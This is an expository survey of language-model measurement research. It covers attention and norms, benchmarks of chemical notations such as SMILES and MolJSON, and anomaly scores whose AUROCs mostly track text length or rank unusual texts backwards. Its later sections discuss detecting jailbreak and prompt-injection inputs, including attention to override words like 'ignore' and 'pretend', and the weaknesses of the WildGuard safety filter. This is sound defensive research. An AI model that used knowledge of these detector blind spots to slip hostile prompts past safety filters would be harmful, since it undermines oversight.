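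A large norm can still be informative to an outside observer. It may show that successive layers have added similar vectors, or that the model has added a lot of information to a token. If most of the norm comes from a few very large coordinates, these remain large relative to the others after normalisation, so later blocks can respond to them. In that case, the pattern of coordinates affects the model, and the norm only summarises that pattern.

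State steering shows how easily the effects of length and direction can be confused. If the stored vector points in exactly the same direction as the current one, adding it lengthens the current vector but leaves the next block's input unchanged. The only effect is that later updates turn the vector less. Any other effect must come from a difference in direction between the two vectors.

Raw norms are also useless for comparing the competence of different models. On TruthfulQA, *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* found an average norm of 13 for Llama 3.2 1B and 6,420 for Gemma 3 1B, and Gemma hallucinated the most. To link norms to competence, researchers would need to compare correct and wrong answers of similar length that the same model gave to the same questions.

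## Nine notations for the same molecules

Chemists can write one molecule in many ways, so researchers can ask about the same molecule and change only the notation. Raja, Morris and Chai did this with MolRepBench, which tests 16 language models on the same chemistry questions in nine notations. MolJSON, which was published after all 16 models were released, came second, ahead of every version of the much more common SMILES. The attention measurements did not match these results well. Two notations that received similarly high attention differed greatly in what a probe could read from the model's vectors.

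### One molecule, several notations

The table shows the amino acid L-alanine in three of the nine notations.

| Notation | L-alanine |
|---|---|
| Canonical SMILES | `CC(N)C(=O)O` |
| IUPAC name | (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C3H7NO2/c1-2(4)3(5)6/h2H,4H2,1H3,(H,5,6)` |

SMILES follows the chain of atoms, puts branches in parentheses and leaves out most hydrogen atoms. An IUPAC name uses the vocabulary of chemistry textbooks. InChI, a database identifier, starts with the chemical formula and then numbers the atoms to describe the bonds.

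MolJSON lists a molecule's atoms and then its bonds in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. L-alanine has six entries for its non-hydrogen atoms, such as `{"id":"N1","element":"N"}` for the nitrogen, and five for the bonds between them. The double bond between carbon and oxygen is `{"source":"C3","target":"O1","order":2.0}`. Without spaces, the full text takes nearly 400 characters, compared with 11 in SMILES. Chemical Markup Language (CML) is an older format that lists atoms and bonds in XML. The other notations are SELFIES and three variants of SMILES.

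SMILES and IUPAC names are common in chemical databases, papers and patents, so the models in MolRepBench have probably seen many examples of both. They are very unlikely to have seen MolJSON, which *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) introduced specifically for language models.

The notations do not contain exactly the same information. The "2S" in the IUPAC name specifies the molecule's handedness, which canonical SMILES and MolJSON omit. CML gives the number of hydrogen atoms attached to each atom, while readers of MolJSON must infer most of them.

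### The benchmark and its results

In five of MolRepBench's eight tasks, models count atoms, identify groups of atoms such as esters, estimate four chemical properties, choose the molecule that fits a description, and write a molecule from a description. In the other three, they answer yes or no to whether two texts describe the same molecule, two *tautomers* (forms that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom), or two charge states of one molecule.

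For each model and task, Raja and colleagues found the notation with the highest average score. They gave one point to that notation and one to each other notation statistically indistinguishable from it. Because they scored the four properties separately, a notation could earn up to 176 points, 11 for each model. The last column of the table leaves out the same-molecule task.

| Notation | Points | Points without the same-molecule task |
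|---|---|---|
| CML | 81 | 67 |
| MolJSON | 75 | 62 |
| InChI | 72 | 71 |
| Canonical SMILES | 66 | 66 |
| IUPAC name | 64 | 64 |
| Isomeric SMILES | 63 | 63 |
| Randomized SMILES | 38 | 34 |
| DeepSMILES | 30 | 30 |
| SELFIES | 13 | 13 |

Raja and colleagues conclude that performance depends less on familiarity with a notation than on the ability to work out the structure it describes. If exposure to a notation determined competence with it, SMILES and IUPAC names should lead and MolJSON should come last. They also call SMILES rarely optimal, which is too strong, because canonical SMILES was among the best notations in 38 percent of comparisons, compared with 46 percent for CML. On average, nearly three notations tied for best in each comparison.

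MolJSON's second place also depends on the same-molecule task. Guessing should give an accuracy of about 0.5 on this task, but nearly all models scored close to 0.25 with most notations. Such uniform results below chance suggest a fault in the pairs or their labels. The two molecules in some pairs also differ only in handedness, which MolJSON cannot express, so a model reading MolJSON cannot tell them apart. Without this task, MolJSON falls to sixth place, four points behind canonical SMILES.

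This weaker result is still evidence against a close link between exposure and competence, because a notation the models had almost certainly never seen worked about as well as one they had seen often.

### Information that a notation makes explicit

Many of the differences depend on what a notation states directly. InChI includes the chemical formula, and with 12 of the 16 models it was among the best notations for counting atoms. Hydrogen-bond donors are mostly nitrogen and oxygen atoms that carry hydrogen. CML gives the hydrogen count for each atom, and with 13 models it was among the best notations for counting donors, while MolJSON was not among the best with any model.

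In all 16 models, IUPAC names were among the best notations for matching molecules to descriptions. The descriptions often contain parts of systematic names, so a model can find the answer partly by matching words. How well a model does with a notation therefore depends on the task as well as how common the notation was in training.

Runcie and colleagues found a similar advantage for explicit structure. They asked GPT-5 to count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms in molecules that were added to a public database after GPT-5's release. It answered correctly 98.5 percent of the time with MolJSON, 92.2 percent with SMILES and 82.7 percent with IUPAC names. It averaged 1,021 tokens per answer with MolJSON and 1,854 with SMILES. Runcie and colleagues suggest that the model first has to reconstruct the molecule's graph from SMILES, which takes extra work and introduces errors.

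### A new notation with familiar parts

MolJSON is a new notation made of familiar parts. Language models are trained on large amounts of JSON and have learned the chemical symbols for the elements. Older chemical file formats also list atoms and bonds, and some of them use JSON. A model could therefore read MolJSON by combining what it has already learned.

A translation test by Runcie and colleagues illustrates how much MolJSON shares with older formats. GPT-5-mini converted molecules from MOL V2000, which lists atoms and bonds in two tables, to MolJSON with 81.7 percent accuracy. The researchers attribute this score to how few changes the conversion required. In the other direction, accuracy was only 22.1 percent.

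MolRepBench therefore separates competence from exposure to an exact notation, but not from exposure to the notation's components. Researchers could test the effect of familiar vocabulary by replacing words such as "atoms", "bonds" and "source" with invented ones and explaining them in the prompt. MolJSON's explicit structure would be the more likely cause of its success if accuracy stayed high, and its familiar vocabulary would be if accuracy fell sharply.

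Additional training on a notation can still help. ChemDFM-R is Qwen2.5-14B trained further on chemical data, probably mostly in SMILES. Raja and colleagues compared both models' estimates of logP, a measure of how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water. The rank correlation with the reference values rose from 0.215 to 0.838 after the chemical training when molecules were written in canonical SMILES, but changed only from 0.217 to 0.186 when they were written in MolJSON.

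But not every improvement came from knowing SMILES better. ChemDFM-v2.0 is also based on Qwen2.5-14B, and its accuracy at recognizing tautomers rose from the base model's 0.100 to 0.656 with canonical SMILES and from 0.168 to 0.672 with MolJSON. The base model's scores were far below chance, so it may often have failed to give a usable yes-or-no answer. The extra training could have raised both scores by teaching the model to follow the question format.

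### Attention and the length of a notation

Raja and colleagues examined attention in layers 17 to 24 of Qwen3-4B for 50 molecules. The last token's attention to the molecule was roughly 5 to 10 times as high for CML and MolJSON as for canonical SMILES. By contrast, attention among the molecule's own tokens was about 20 times as high for SMILES as for CML and MolJSON.

The length of the notations is a simpler explanation for both results than the model's familiarity with them. If high attention meant familiarity, the newest notation would be more familiar than SMILES by last-token attention but less familiar by attention within the molecule.

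Canonical SMILES has a median length of 28 tokens and SELFIES has a median of 101, while InChI, MolJSON and CML are even longer. A longer span tends to receive more total attention, and an attention sink can make this effect stronger. Suppose the first token is the sink, with a value of 1,000 before softmax divides by the total, and every other token has a value of 1. If the prompt contains 60 other tokens, a molecule of 28 tokens receives 28/1,088, or 2.6 percent, of the attention, while a molecule of 280 tokens receives 280/1,340, or 20.9 percent, which is about eight times as much.

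Attention within the molecule can fall for the same reason. The weights from any one token sum to at most 1, so the average weight over all n² pairs of tokens in the molecule is at most 1/n. This maximum is 0.036 for 28 tokens and 0.0018 for 560, which is 20 times smaller. If Raja and colleagues averaged over pairs, a large difference in length could produce most of their result. They instead suggest that compact notations encourage richer interaction between tokens, but their measurement does not establish this.

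It is also unclear how they treated length in the last-token measurement. They define this measurement as the share of attention that falls on the molecule, and they attribute the high values for CML and MolJSON to the length of those notations. But the caption of their chart calls the values "length-normalised". If they had divided the share by the number of tokens, a larger total share could not explain the difference.

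### Attention, probes and task scores

Raja and colleagues also trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B's vectors at layer 24, using 1,000 molecules. The probes predicted molecular weight, logP and polar surface area (the area of a molecule's surface that belongs to polar atoms). They worked best with MolJSON and well with the SMILES variants, but gave weaker results with CML on all three properties.

CML and MolJSON both received high last-token attention, so high attention did not reliably indicate that a probe could read chemical properties from the vectors. The next table adds task scores for the same model with its reasoning mode on. The polar surface area score is a rank correlation with the reference values, and the other scores are shares of correct answers.

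| | Canonical SMILES | MolJSON | CML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token attention, relative to SMILES | 1 | about 5–10 | about 5–10 |
| Linear probes | good | best | weak |
| Counting atoms | 0.740 | 0.800 | 0.995 |
| Counting hydrogen-bond donors | 0.300 | 0.520 | 0.785 |
| Estimating polar surface area | 0.642 | 0.396 | 0.496 |
| Matching descriptions | 0.821 | 0.795 | 0.282 |

The task scores do not follow attention or probe quality. CML gave nearly perfect atom counts, but its score for matching descriptions was close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four molecules. Each description-matching prompt contains all four molecules, so it is very long in CML, which may have contributed to the poor score.

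MolJSON gave the best probe results overall, but it had the lowest correlation of all nine notations when Qwen3-4B estimated polar surface area itself.

For logP and polar surface area, by contrast, the model's own estimates were much better than the probes' predictions across all notations. Raja and colleagues suggest that the model works out these properties while generating an answer instead of storing them in a form that a linear probe can read. If so, measurements of the question alone would miss that computation.

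### Diffuse attention in MolLingo

The heatmaps in *MolLingo* come from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and show diffuse attention on raw SMILES and focused attention on named blocks such as pyridine. The researchers gave the model a molecule followed by a description of a biological function linked to one part of it. They measured the average attention between the words for that function and the tokens of each part of the molecule. The paper concludes that the ability to associate structure with function "is absent with raw SMILES input".

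The heatmaps do not support such a strong conclusion. They cover one molecule in one model, and the model did not have to answer a question about it. They show that a familiar chemical name can attract attention from related words, but not that the model fails to use a structure when it has no name. Information from SMILES could reach later tokens indirectly, through other tokens and layers.

In MolRepBench, Qwen3-4B chose the molecule that matched a description 82.1 percent of the time from canonical SMILES alone. This shows that a small language model can connect raw SMILES with descriptions of molecules, so language models probably don't lack this ability in general. Qwen3-4B is newer than Qwen2-7B, the model in the heatmaps, so its result does not show what Qwen2-7B can do.

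A useful control would attach the names to the wrong blocks. The heatmaps would mainly reflect associations between words if attention followed the names, but attention that stayed with the correct structures would be better evidence that the model understood the blocks themselves.

*MolLingo* does report better results with named blocks on a practical task, modifying drugs to make them less toxic to the liver. With raw SMILES, GPT-5.4's changes made the predicted toxicity score 32.1 percent worse on average, while the block-based system improved it by 13.0 percent using the same model. That system also revises each molecule over several rounds and keeps the best version, which may account for part of the gain.

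These results provide little evidence about the heatmaps because the comparison does not include a block-based version of Qwen2-7B. With raw SMILES, Qwen2-7B improved the toxicity score by 8.6 percent, but this figure is uncertain because the paper lists identical results for a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Conversion as a test of familiarity

Deng and Morris (2026), in *MolReps*, note that MolRepBench compares performance across notations but does not directly measure a model's familiarity with each one. They propose measuring familiarity by asking models to convert molecules from one notation to another. Their dataset contains 9,600 questions about 200 molecules in ten forms, including images but not MolJSON.

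Before additional training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced the correct molecule in only 4.0 percent of text conversions. Nearly all its successes came from rewriting a molecule in the standard form of the notation it was already in. The highest score on this task, averaged over this model and a related one that also accepts images, was 73.9 percent for SELFIES, even though SELFIES is uncommon in public data and was the weakest notation in MolRepBench. Deng and Morris scored the molecule rather than the exact text, so a model could succeed by copying the input, which makes the high score poor evidence that the models are familiar with SELFIES.

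Conversion accuracy can also depend on direction. After additional training, the models converted SMILES to InChI with 100 percent accuracy on molecules from the training data, but reached only 19.1 percent when converting InChI to SMILES. A single familiarity score for InChI would not show this difference.

The additional training raised the text-only model's overall accuracy from 4.0 to 75.1 percent on new questions about the training molecules. On 20 other molecules, accuracy fell from 3.9 to 3.1 percent, although the share of chemically valid outputs rose from 20.4 to 58.1 percent. The model had learned to write valid text in these notations but still could not reliably convert new molecules.

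The dataset therefore measures how well a model converts between notations, which may depend on its familiarity with them but is not the same as familiarity. Deng and Morris did not count how often each notation occurred in the original training data or compare the model's internal responses to common and rare notations.

Two of the 16 models in MolRepBench are from the OLMo family, whose developers publish their training data. Researchers could count how often SMILES, InChI and CML occur in that data, then compare the counts with task scores and internal measurements from the same model. The counts would measure exposure directly, but researchers would still need to account for differences in length and in the information each notation makes explicit.

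## Text length and reversed anomaly scores

If a model's internal measurements reflect familiarity, scores built from them should rank unusual texts as more unusual than ordinary ones. Saghir (2026) tested such scores on small language models in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. One score, adapted from a published method, mostly ranked texts by their length. Another used measurements that did differ between ordinary and unusual texts, but on some tasks it ranked the unusual texts as more ordinary.

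### What counts as unusual

Saghir calls a text *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different group than a chosen reference set. In one test, the reference set is ordinary text messages and the out-of-distribution texts are spam. The definition does not refer to the language model's training data, which may well have contained a lot of spam. A score that ranks spam as unusual is therefore evidence that the model processes spam differently from ordinary messages, but not that spam was rare in its training data.

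Out-of-distribution texts can be easier for a model to predict. In the first version of Saghir's paper, from April 2026, texts that try to smuggle instructions into a model's input had a perplexity of 256.2, compared with 463.9 for their reference texts. Jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, had a higher perplexity than their reference texts, at 42.1 compared with 28.3.

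### Nine features and a distance

Saghir's nine *trajectory features* describe how a text's vectors change from layer to layer. None of them is attention entropy or the residual norm, but they come from the same forward pass:

- Four use the cosine similarity between the last token's vectors in neighbouring layers. They record its mean, its minimum, how often the vector changes direction sharply in the late layers, and how such changes are balanced between early and late layers.
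- One is the same cosine similarity at a single early layer, 17 percent of the way through the network.
- Two describe how far the vectors of all tokens lie from their common centre: how steeply this spread changes with depth, and how much it varies between layers.
- Two compare the updates from the attention and feed-forward blocks. They record how closely the updates agree in direction, and how attention's share of their combined length changes between early and late layers.

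The first version of the paper tested the features on six language models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters: SmolLM2-360M, Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its main analyses use Qwen3-0.6B.

Saghir turned the nine features into a ranking in two ways. A linear classifier learned from labelled texts of both groups. A distance score used only the reference texts: it took the centre of their features and gave a new text a higher score the farther it lay from that centre. The usual formula is the Mahalanobis distance. If z is the list of a text's features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference texts, then

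D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For uncorrelated features, D² is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, with each distance measured in the reference group's standard deviations. A text that lies 2 standard deviations from the mean in one feature, 1 in another and 0 in the rest has a D² of 5. Detectors often use such distances because nobody can collect labelled examples of every unusual input in advance.

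### Matching texts by length

In most of Saghir's tests, the unusual texts were much longer than the reference texts. Spam messages averaged 51 tokens and ordinary messages 21. Jailbreak prompts averaged 331 tokens and harmless prompts 103. Any measurement that changes with length will separate such groups, regardless of the texts' content.

*Length matching* removes most of this difference. Saghir sorted the texts into ten bins by length and drew a subsample within each bin so that the two groups had similar lengths. Suppose a test has 400 short and 100 long ordinary messages, and 50 short and 450 long spam messages. A score that is high for every long message and low for every short one has an AUROC of 0.85. Matching keeps 50 short and 100 long messages from each group, and the AUROC of the same score falls to 0.5.

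In the example, matching also discards 70 percent of the messages, and Saghir's own matching discarded about the same share of the spam data. The remaining texts are atypical, since most ordinary messages are short and most spam messages are long. If the bins are wide, some difference in length may remain within them.

Matching texts by length tests whether a score provides information beyond length. A score that fails this test can still be useful to a spam filter, because spam is longer. But counting tokens provides the same information without running a language model.

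### A score that mostly reflected length

The score that failed this test was an adaptation of D²HScore. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D²HScore*, designed the original to detect false content in generated answers. It has two parts. *Dispersion* is the average distance of the answer's token vectors from their common centre:

dispersion at a layer = (1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c‖

Here T is the number of tokens, hₜ is the vector of token t and c is the mean of all T vectors. To compute *drift*, the method selects the tokens at each layer that receive the most attention from the final token, averages their vectors, and measures how far this average moves by the next layer. It then averages each part over the layers, rescales both and adds them with equal weight.

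Ding and colleagues expect dispersion and drift to be large for correct answers, because they take varied and changing vectors as a sign of richer processing. With Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, dispersion separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74, and drift with 0.76. Ding and colleagues compared the combined score with seven others, but not with answer length.

Saghir applied the score to input texts instead of generated answers. The table shows the score's AUROCs before and after length matching. The last column, from the first version of the paper, gives the AUROC of the token count alone.

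| Unusual texts | Adapted D²HScore, all lengths | Adapted D²HScore, matched lengths | Token count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.919 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.874 |

The adapted score did no better than a token count at detecting spam and slightly worse at detecting jailbreak prompts. After matching, it was close to chance on both. The AUROC of 0.455 is not clear evidence of a reversed ranking, because a matched sample can be small. With 150 texts in each group, for example, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03.

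The first token may explain part of the dependence on length, if the adapted score includes it. The original score covers only the tokens of an answer, but an input text also includes the first token, which often has a massive activation. Suppose the first token's vector has a norm of 1,000 and the other norms are small enough to treat as zero. The dispersion for a message of T tokens is then 2,000(T − 1)/T², which is about 91 for 21 tokens and 38 for 51. If low dispersion counts as unusual, the longer message ranks as more unusual regardless of its content.

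Drift has a similar weakness. The first token is often an attention sink, so last-token attention usually selects it. If the method selects the top 10 percent of tokens, the sink is one of two selected tokens in a 20-token text but one of five in a 50-token text, so its large vector affects the average more in the shorter text.

Other scores still worked after length matching. In the first version of the paper, the distance score based on trajectory features had length-matched AUROCs of 0.848 on spam and 0.850 on jailbreak prompts with Qwen3-0.6B. A distance based only on the last layer's vectors reached 0.909 on spam. So the model still processed spam differently from ordinary messages of similar length, but the adapted D²HScore did not capture the difference.

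### Attention entropy and length

Attention entropy also depended strongly on length in Saghir's data. The table gives the size of its correlation with token count, as reported in the first version of the paper. ToxicChat contains users' messages to a chatbot, and the toxic ones count as unusual.

| Test | Average tokens, reference and unusual | Correlation with attention entropy | Correlation with normalised attention entropy |
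|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 32, 83 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 103, 331 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Hate speech | 27, 28 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Spam | 21, 51 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

Normalisation reduced the correlation in every test, most for hate speech, where both groups have almost the same length. The remaining correlations in the other tests may come partly from real differences between the groups. Jailbreak prompts are longer than harmless prompts and also differ in content, so any measure that depends on content will also correlate with length across the whole dataset.

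Averaging entropy over all positions does not solve the problem, because the maximum for the average still grows with the number of tokens T:

(1/T) Σₜ log t = log(T!)/T ≈ log T − 1

At the average lengths in the table, this maximum is 3.67 nats for harmless prompts and 4.81 nats for jailbreak prompts. Before controlling for length, the average attention entropy of Qwen3-4B separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.89. Token count separated them almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.874, so the entropy result provides little evidence that jailbreak prompts spread attention more widely than harmless prompts of the same length.

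Length also makes individual heads harder to interpret. In the five heads that mattered most for detecting jailbreak prompts, attention entropy was 0.32 to 1.28 nats higher on jailbreak prompts than on harmless ones. A head that always spreads its attention evenly would show a rise of 1.17 nats just from the difference in average length. The first version of the paper suggests that entropy rises because the five heads become "vigilant" and look more broadly for suspicious instructions. The words they attend to are better evidence for this than the rise in entropy. The heads gave words such as "ignore" and "pretend" 3.8 times as much attention on jailbreak prompts, and gave "you" and "your" only a fifth as much.

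WildGuard, a safety filter, is a language model that classifies harmful requests. Its confidence scores had the same weakness as attention entropy, with their AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.54 after length matching. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem for scores that predict whether an answer is correct. If length affects both the score and the method that marks answers as correct, the AUROC is biased in one direction, and a larger sample does not remove the bias.

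A finding can also hold after controlling for length. Li and colleagues compared tokens with low and high attention entropy in written-out reasoning, then repeated the analysis on only the first 512 tokens of each response. Low-entropy tokens still attended to fewer earlier positions. The difference in how far back the tokens attended shrank, so part of it had come from position and the length of the visible text.

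### Features that separate groups but rank them backwards

Length cannot explain the distance score's poor result on the hate-speech test, because ordinary and hateful tweets have almost the same length. On length-matched tweets that Saghir held out for testing, a linear classifier trained on the nine features had an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance score calculated from the same features had one of 0.444. The features therefore contained information about which tweets were hateful, but ordinary tweets tended to lie farther from the centre of the reference set than hateful ones.

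ToxicChat showed the same contrast. The main pattern also held when Saghir changed the feature selection and the language model. Saghir then applied the method, without further changes, to two new datasets. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.467 on Civil Comments, where toxic online comments counted as unusual, and 0.435 on a set of tweets, where ironic tweets did. The reversal on ironic tweets shows that the effect is not limited to harmful language.

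These reversals are modest. If each group had 500 texts, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.018, so a score of 0.444 would be about three standard errors below chance, and 0.467 would be less than two below. The results are good evidence that the distance score fails to rank these groups as unusual, but weaker evidence that it would rank them backwards on every new sample.

The reversal does not occur in every task. In the first version, the matched AUROCs of 0.848 on spam and 0.850 on jailbreak prompts are in the expected direction. That version also reports 0.605 on hate speech and 0.580 on ToxicChat for the distance score, which contradicts the later finding of a reversal. One possible reason is that Saghir chose the first version's nine features from a pool of 21 by removing those that did not help the distance score tell the groups apart. This selection uses the labels,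 so part of the score's performance may depend on them even though no labels are needed to apply it.

The first version contains much stronger reversals for separate embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. On jailbreak prompts, scores from seven such models had AUROCs between 0.10 and 0.48, without the length control that Saghir used elsewhere. An AUROC of 0.10 means a random jailbreak prompt scored below a random harmless prompt 90 percent of the time, so that score separated the two groups well but in the wrong order. The paper nevertheless describes these results as a failure of the embedding models.

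Features are *separable* if some rule can use them to tell two groups apart. A trained classifier can show this, but it learns the direction of the difference from the labels. A valid anomaly score must be higher for the unusual group, with the direction chosen by the researcher in advance. Probes and trained classifiers therefore cannot show that low attention entropy or a large norm indicates familiarity, even when their AUROCs are high.

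### Centre and spread

A distance score can rank an unusual group as ordinary because the average distance depends on the group's spread as well as its centre. Let c be the centre of the reference texts, m the centre of another group and z the features of one text in that group. Each text's distance from c has two parts:

z − c = (z − m) + (m − c)

Squaring the length gives

‖z − c‖² = ‖z − m‖² + ‖m − c‖² + 2 (z − m)·(m − c)

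When we average over the group, the last term disappears, because the average of z − m is zero. This leaves

average of ‖z − c‖² = ‖m − c‖² + average of ‖z − m‖²

The first term on the right is the squared distance between the two centres. The second is the group's own spread, which for a single feature is its variance. For the reference group, the first term is zero, so its average score equals its spread.

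Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 in the reference group. The average squared distance from 0 is 4. An unusual group with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 has an average of only 1 + 1 = 2, even though its mean is farther from 0. If both groups are normally distributed, the distance score has an AUROC of 0.41, so it is backward: an unusual text usually scores lower than a reference text. Ranking the texts by the feature's value instead gives an AUROC of 0.67, because the unusual group tends to have higher values.

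Dividing by the reference group's standard deviation, as in the Mahalanobis distance, does not prevent the reversal. With nine uncorrelated features, the reference group has an average D² of 9. If an unusual group lies half a standard deviation away in every feature and has half the variance, its average D² is 9 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 6.75.

Saghir found this pattern in the tasks with reversed rankings. The centres of the unusual groups were farther from the reference centre than the centre of the reference texts was, but the texts within each unusual group lay closer together. This is plausible for a narrow category of text. Hateful tweets, for example, may resemble one another more than the ordinary tweets in a reference set do, because the ordinary tweets cover many subjects and styles.

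Image models have a similar problem. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers scored 2.389 bits per dimension and the animals and vehicles 3.464, where a lower score means a more probable image.

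The reversal occurred in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher probabilities to the animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the location and variance of the two sets of images and the shape of the model's probability function. The one-feature example has the same asymmetry. If the narrow group becomes the reference, its average squared distance from its centre is 1, while the broad group's average squared distance from that same centre is 1 + 4 = 5, so the broad group correctly ranks as unusual.

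### Equalising the spread

If a tight spread were the only problem, widening it should correct the ranking. Saghir tested this by using the labels to equalise the spread of the two groups while keeping their centres fixed. This improved the ranking on some tasks and worsened it on others.

The effect depends on which group had the larger spread to begin with. The table compares two possible unusual groups with a reference group that has mean 0 and variance 4. The AUROCs assume normal distributions.

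| Unusual group | Average squared distance | AUROC of the distance score | Average after equalising | AUROC after equalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, variance 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 5 | 0.54 |
| Mean 1, variance 9 | 10 | 0.64 | 5 | 0.54 |

Equalising corrects the ranking of the narrow group but removes most of the distance score's advantage on the broad group. Both results then depend only on the distance between the centres, which is small. A distance score may therefore work on one kind of unusual text mainly because those texts vary a lot, and fail on another because those texts vary little.

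A larger average distance does not guarantee a correct ranking either. If nine unusual texts have a squared distance of 1, a tenth has 100, and every reference text has 4, the unusual group has the higher average, at 10.9. Nine of its ten texts still rank below every reference text. Even when two groups have equal overall spread, most texts in one can rank below all the texts in the other.

A detector also could not use equalising, because equalising requires already knowing which texts are unusual, and the detector is meant to identify them.

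### Choosing the direction before seeing the labels

Reversing the score would raise an AUROC of 0.444 to 0.556, but reversing the same score for jailbreak prompts would lower its AUROC from 0.850 to 0.150. Someone who receives a new kind of text without labels cannot know which direction applies.

Researchers who use attention entropy or norms as signs of familiarity expect familiar text to have lower entropy and longer vectors. They should fix the predicted direction, along with the layer and heads, before looking at the labels. Ostmeier and colleagues fixed the direction in advance. Brzezinka's AUROCs for names ignore direction, so they cannot reveal a backward ranking.

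They should also report each result with and without length matching, alongside the AUROC of token count alone. The membership benchmarks with shifted dates and the chemical notations with very different token counts need similar controls. If the AUROC is high for all texts but near 0.5 for length-matched ones, the score mostly measures length. If it is clearly below 0.5 for length-matched texts, the score may still carry information, but the assumed direction is wrong for that kind of text.

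Fixing the direction of the score also prevents differences in spread from reversing the ranking in simple cases. If both groups have normally distributed entropies, the rule "higher entropy is more unusual" ranks them correctly whenever the unusual group has the higher mean, whatever the variances. A rule that flags any entropy far from the reference average doesn't require predicting the direction, but it can rank a group with a different mean as ordinary if that group's entropies vary less than the reference group's.
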